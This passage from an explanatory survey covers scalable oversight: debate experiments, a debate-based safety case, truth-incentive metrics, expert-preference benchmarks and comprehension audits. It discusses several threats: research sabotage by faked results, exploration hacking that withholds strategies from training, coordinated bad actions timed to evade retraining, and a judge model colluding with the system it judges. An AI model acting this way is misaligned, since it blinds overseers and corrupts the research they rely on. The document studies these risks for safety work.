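Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use weaker AI models in their place. This lets them compare far more methods, but it doesn't measure how people judge. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, debate beat the lone adviser by 10 percentage points with human judges and by 22 with model judges (76% against 54%), so testing only models would have greatly overestimated the benefit for people.

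The largest comparison of this kind is *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton and colleagues (2024). According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, in tests where the stronger model chose which answer to defend, adding an opponent had no consistent effect on the judges' overall accuracy. Judges did better with the opponent when the model had chosen the wrong answer, but worse when it had chosen the right one.

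*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) examines how much of debate's benefit comes from rebuttals. On hard questions, model judges were right 56.7% of the time with a single adviser, 62.0% with separate advisers for both sides, and 65.7% with a debate. Hearing both sides accounted for more of the gain than hearing their rebuttals. On easy questions, debate and separate advisers were almost equal, at 82.5% and 82.2%.

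Letting a judge check a few facts can make a debate less reliable. In an informal experiment in 2026, model judges could ask another model whether statements about a fictional world were true. With no checks, the larger judge sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9% of 318 debates. This rose to 8.8% with one check and was 5.3% with five. There were no such mistakes in a set of 39 debates with 20 checks. Sometimes the checking model wrongly rejected an honest statement. Other times the judge confirmed something true but irrelevant and gave the dishonest debater credit for it. A person who can make only a few checks might be misled in the same way, but the experiment had no human judges.

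Another 2026 proposal, disagreement resolution, has the models cooperate instead of compete. They look for the exact point on which they disagree, examine the evidence for each side, and either reach agreement or present the remaining dispute to the judge. The judges, again models, were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for ordinary debate. Khan's model judges had reached 76% with debate on different questions, so the advantage of disagreement resolution may depend heavily on the task.

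Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how models judge work that comes with a description of how another AI system did it. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke one of the customer's requirements. The judges were always shown the evidence of any mistake, and they caught almost every one, however detailed the description was. But longer descriptions made some of them reject correct work more often. The most affected model wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations when there was no description and 96% when the description was most elaborate, while the two most advanced models were barely affected. Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it referred to reduced the effect.

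People can react in the opposite way from model judges. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some users accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. A supervisor who tested a detailed report only on model judges might conclude that it made them too strict, and then give it to people whom it makes too lenient.

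## Judging whether a scheme is good enough to rely on

Experiments with human judges need questions that someone can already answer. A developer who wants to rely on a scheme for other questions needs a reason to expect the results to carry over to a particular system and job. The developer can give that reason in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting.

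*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) outlines a safety case for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in an offline data centre. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours on something that would take humans one or two weeks, and receive something like a research paper. They then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

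Buhl and colleagues build the case on four claims: the system has become good at debate, good debaters are mostly honest, the system stays honest in use, and the setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

### The system has become good at debate

The developer has to show that neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy. It helps to show that further training brings little improvement, but that isn't enough, because a system might avoid certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. One test is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it probably wasn't avoiding better strategies. But nobody knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and Buhl and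 colleagues consider this a major gap.

A system can still become good at debate when its human judges make mistakes, but those mistakes affect which skills it learns. If judges overlook dropout figures in tables, a skilled debater will take advantage of that. More thorough training could then make the system less honest.

### Good debaters are mostly honest

To support this claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure in which a judge assesses every possible argument and counterargument. This procedure would take far too many resources to run. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as the procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true.

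Theorems about debate can support the comparison, but whether the answers are true depends on the judges. In this safety case, a model judge that imitates people decides the debates, which adds a second source of error. If people are wrong about 3% of the questions and the model judge departs from their answers on 2%, it could be wrong about up to 5%. The model judge might also deliberately misrepresent people's views, perhaps in collusion with the system it is judging.

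A developer can measure how much the model judge's answers differ from people's by asking people a sample of the same questions. To measure how often the people themselves are wrong, the developer has to run trial debates on questions with known answers, and the error rate on those may not hold for other questions.

Even accurate judges can approve a bad argument if its terms change meaning between subclaims. In the caffeine review, a debater could use "dropouts" in one subclaim to mean only students who left the university, and in another to mean everyone who missed the exam. A judge who saw one subclaim at a time might approve both. Cross-examination can catch this kind of inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate can't.

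### The system stays honest in use

The developer continues debate training after release, holding debates on every answer and action and retraining the system at regular intervals. Each finished paper also has to pass several debates before anyone uses it. If a false paper had an independent 20% chance of passing each debate, only about one in 3,000 would pass five. But a paper whose flaw judges always overlook would pass all five.

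The developer has to show that retraining happens often enough to stop the system's behaviour from drifting. However, retraining doesn't make the judges more accurate. The research may move on to questions unlike those in the trial debates, so the developer would also need to keep measuring the judges' error rate on new questions.

### The setting can tolerate the errors that remain

Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. The developer then has to estimate how many bad actions would be enough to sabotage the research, and show that the system is unlikely to take that many before the next reset.

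Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions per run, and sabotage requires 30 bad ones. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million. But if the true rate is 3% because the judges missed errors in testing, the chance is more than 50%.

A low average rate of bad actions doesn't rule out sabotage if those actions are coordinated. A system could take 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others, and still average 1%. Retraining is supposed to prevent this, but it can work only if the debates expose the bad actions. A system might never lose a debate over some kinds of sabotage, such as misleading statements that aren't false.

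Buhl and colleagues limit the case to settings where a few errors can't cause a disaster, and to research questions that don't involve value judgements, where they expect people to have fewer shared biases. Even so, they conclude that the argument is not strong with 2025 techniques, and they expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to secure.

### Measuring how much a procedure rewards the truth

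Researchers testing debate usually measure how often judges reach the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong measure for choosing a training method. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed everything it said would score very well without providing any supervision.

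They propose to measure how much an agent gains by telling the truth. The experimenter runs the procedure once with an agent that argues for the right answer and once with an agent that argues for the wrong one. Each time, the judge gives a probability that the agent's answer is correct. The agent score difference is

ASD = log(*p*_true) − log(*p*_false),

where *p*_true is the judge's probability for the truthful agent's answer and *p*_false is the one for the lying agent's answer. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. They don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. A judge who believes everything gives a probability of 1 both times, so the difference is zero.

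This measure can favour debate even when judges would be more accurate without it. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, a lone adviser convinced judges about 84% of the time when arguing for the truth and 63% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. In debates, the truthful side won 70.1% of the time. If those shares are treated as probabilities, the lone adviser scores 0.29 on this measure and debate scores 0.85. Judges would be slightly more accurate with a lone adviser who told the truth three-quarters of the time than with debate, but debate gives a system much more reason to be truthful.

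Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school maths problems, with a small OpenAI model as the judge. Debate did best, and a lone adviser whom the judge could question did worse than no adviser, perhaps because the conversation gave the adviser more chances to manipulate the judge. The experiment was small and had no human judges.

The measure works only on questions whose true answers the experimenter knows. It also assumes that a model told to lie behaves like one that learned to lie in training. And the average can look good even if the incentives are bad on some questions. Suppose judges give the truthful agent's answer a probability of 90% and the lying agent's 10% on 90 questions, and the reverse on ten questions that mislead them. The average difference in natural log probability is strongly positive, at about 1.8, but training would still reward lying on those ten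 questions.

### Checking whether a judge found the real mistake

A judge can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason. Researchers can test for this with FindTheFlaws, a 2025 collection of data sets by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues. It contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts either confirmed that each solution was correct or marked specific errors in it, so researchers can check whether a judge or an AI critic finds those errors.

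These annotations depend on the experts' judgement, so if the experts missed a flaw, a judge who found it would appear to have rejected a correct solution. The marked errors may also be easier to spot than errors made by a system trained against human judges.

### When experts have to supply the answers

For some questions, expert opinion is the only available substitute for ground truth. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Judging such research is close to the work in Buhl and colleagues' safety case.

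Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time before the discussions, little more than the 50% expected by chance, and 49% of the time afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only when the researcher whose preference was being checked reported strong confidence after the discussion, which happened in fewer than one in five comparisons.

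The benchmark therefore includes only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. Limiting how often any proposal could appear left 92 pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. This implies it agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Models seemed to give too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although they had been instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the question improved their accuracy on those pairs by 17 points.

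The benchmark has only 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs. On 92 independent pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between about 40% and 60%, and the overlap between pairs makes that range wider. Small differences between models are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another, and Fable 5's score is only narrowly better than guessing.

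#### What 77% agreement means

Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would score 77%. But the "right" answer for each pair is one researcher's preference, so this figure measures how often other researchers agree with that person. It comes from comparing the preference with scores from two researchers who were not in that person's discussion.

Suppose all the researchers are right equally often and make their errors independently. Agreement of 77% would mean that each is right about 87% of the time (ruling out the other solution, 13%). About 13% of the benchmark's answers would therefore be wrong, and a perfect judge would score only 87%. A model that scored 60% would actually be right about 64% of the time.

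The answers could also be better than this, because they come from researchers who felt very confident. If the researchers who checked them are right 80% of the time, 77% agreement implies that 95% of the answers are correct. But the answers could be much worse if the researchers share a mistaken view of what makes a good project. All ten came from two organisations, a safety research fellowship and a research centre.

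Recordings of the discussions help explain why the researchers disagreed. In 26% of cases, someone had misread a proposal or didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading could resolve many of these disagreements. In another 44%, the researchers had different expectations about what would work, or different views on what mattered most. Carrying out the research might settle some of the disagreements about what would work, but those about what matters may have no single right answer.

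More time might also help. In the comments on *TASTE*, a reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Another reader objected that the models had no chance to discuss their answers. A co-author replied that reasoning models should be able to use their thinking time more efficiently than a simulated discussion would. But the co-author accepted that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than *pairs* of researchers after a discussion.

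A supervisor can't tell from a low score whether a model has poor judgement or has noticed something the researchers missed. A high score would show that the model can predict what these researchers prefer, and training it to do so would also teach it any mistakes they share.

### What companies do now

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production. A company could still be using them without having published that it does.

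Companies use AI systems to review AI-written code, and people often read little of it themselves. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. In these tasks, Claude does most of the work from a broad request, while a person supervises and approves the result, which they can do without understanding it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

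### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether the people who approve AI-written research understand it. An independent auditor chooses an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. The people responsible have to explain it at short notice, in a meeting of up to about ninety minutes. They can use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

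At least one person has to be able to explain each key aspect of the work, including its design, the main choices in the code and how the team reached its conclusions. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does if researchers in the field don't know. The auditors also look for evidence that the team understood the work when they approved it, since people could study it just before the meeting.

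If the team fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. If the team failed repeatedly, it would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases.

The formula for random checks gives the number of audits needed. If 25% of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Auditors could find problems sooner by also choosing work that shows signs of little human attention, such as code with few review comments.

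The main practical limitation is that Bodkin and colleagues have not tried the audits in a real company yet. They describe the grading criteria as immature and suggest starting with a pilot in which a failure would not stop any work. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes tests of what staff understand.

An audit could reveal that someone approved the caffeine review without knowing how it handled students who dropped out. It would be less likely to catch a team that could explain every decision but wrongly believed that the dropouts did no harm to the results, especially if the auditors believed it too.
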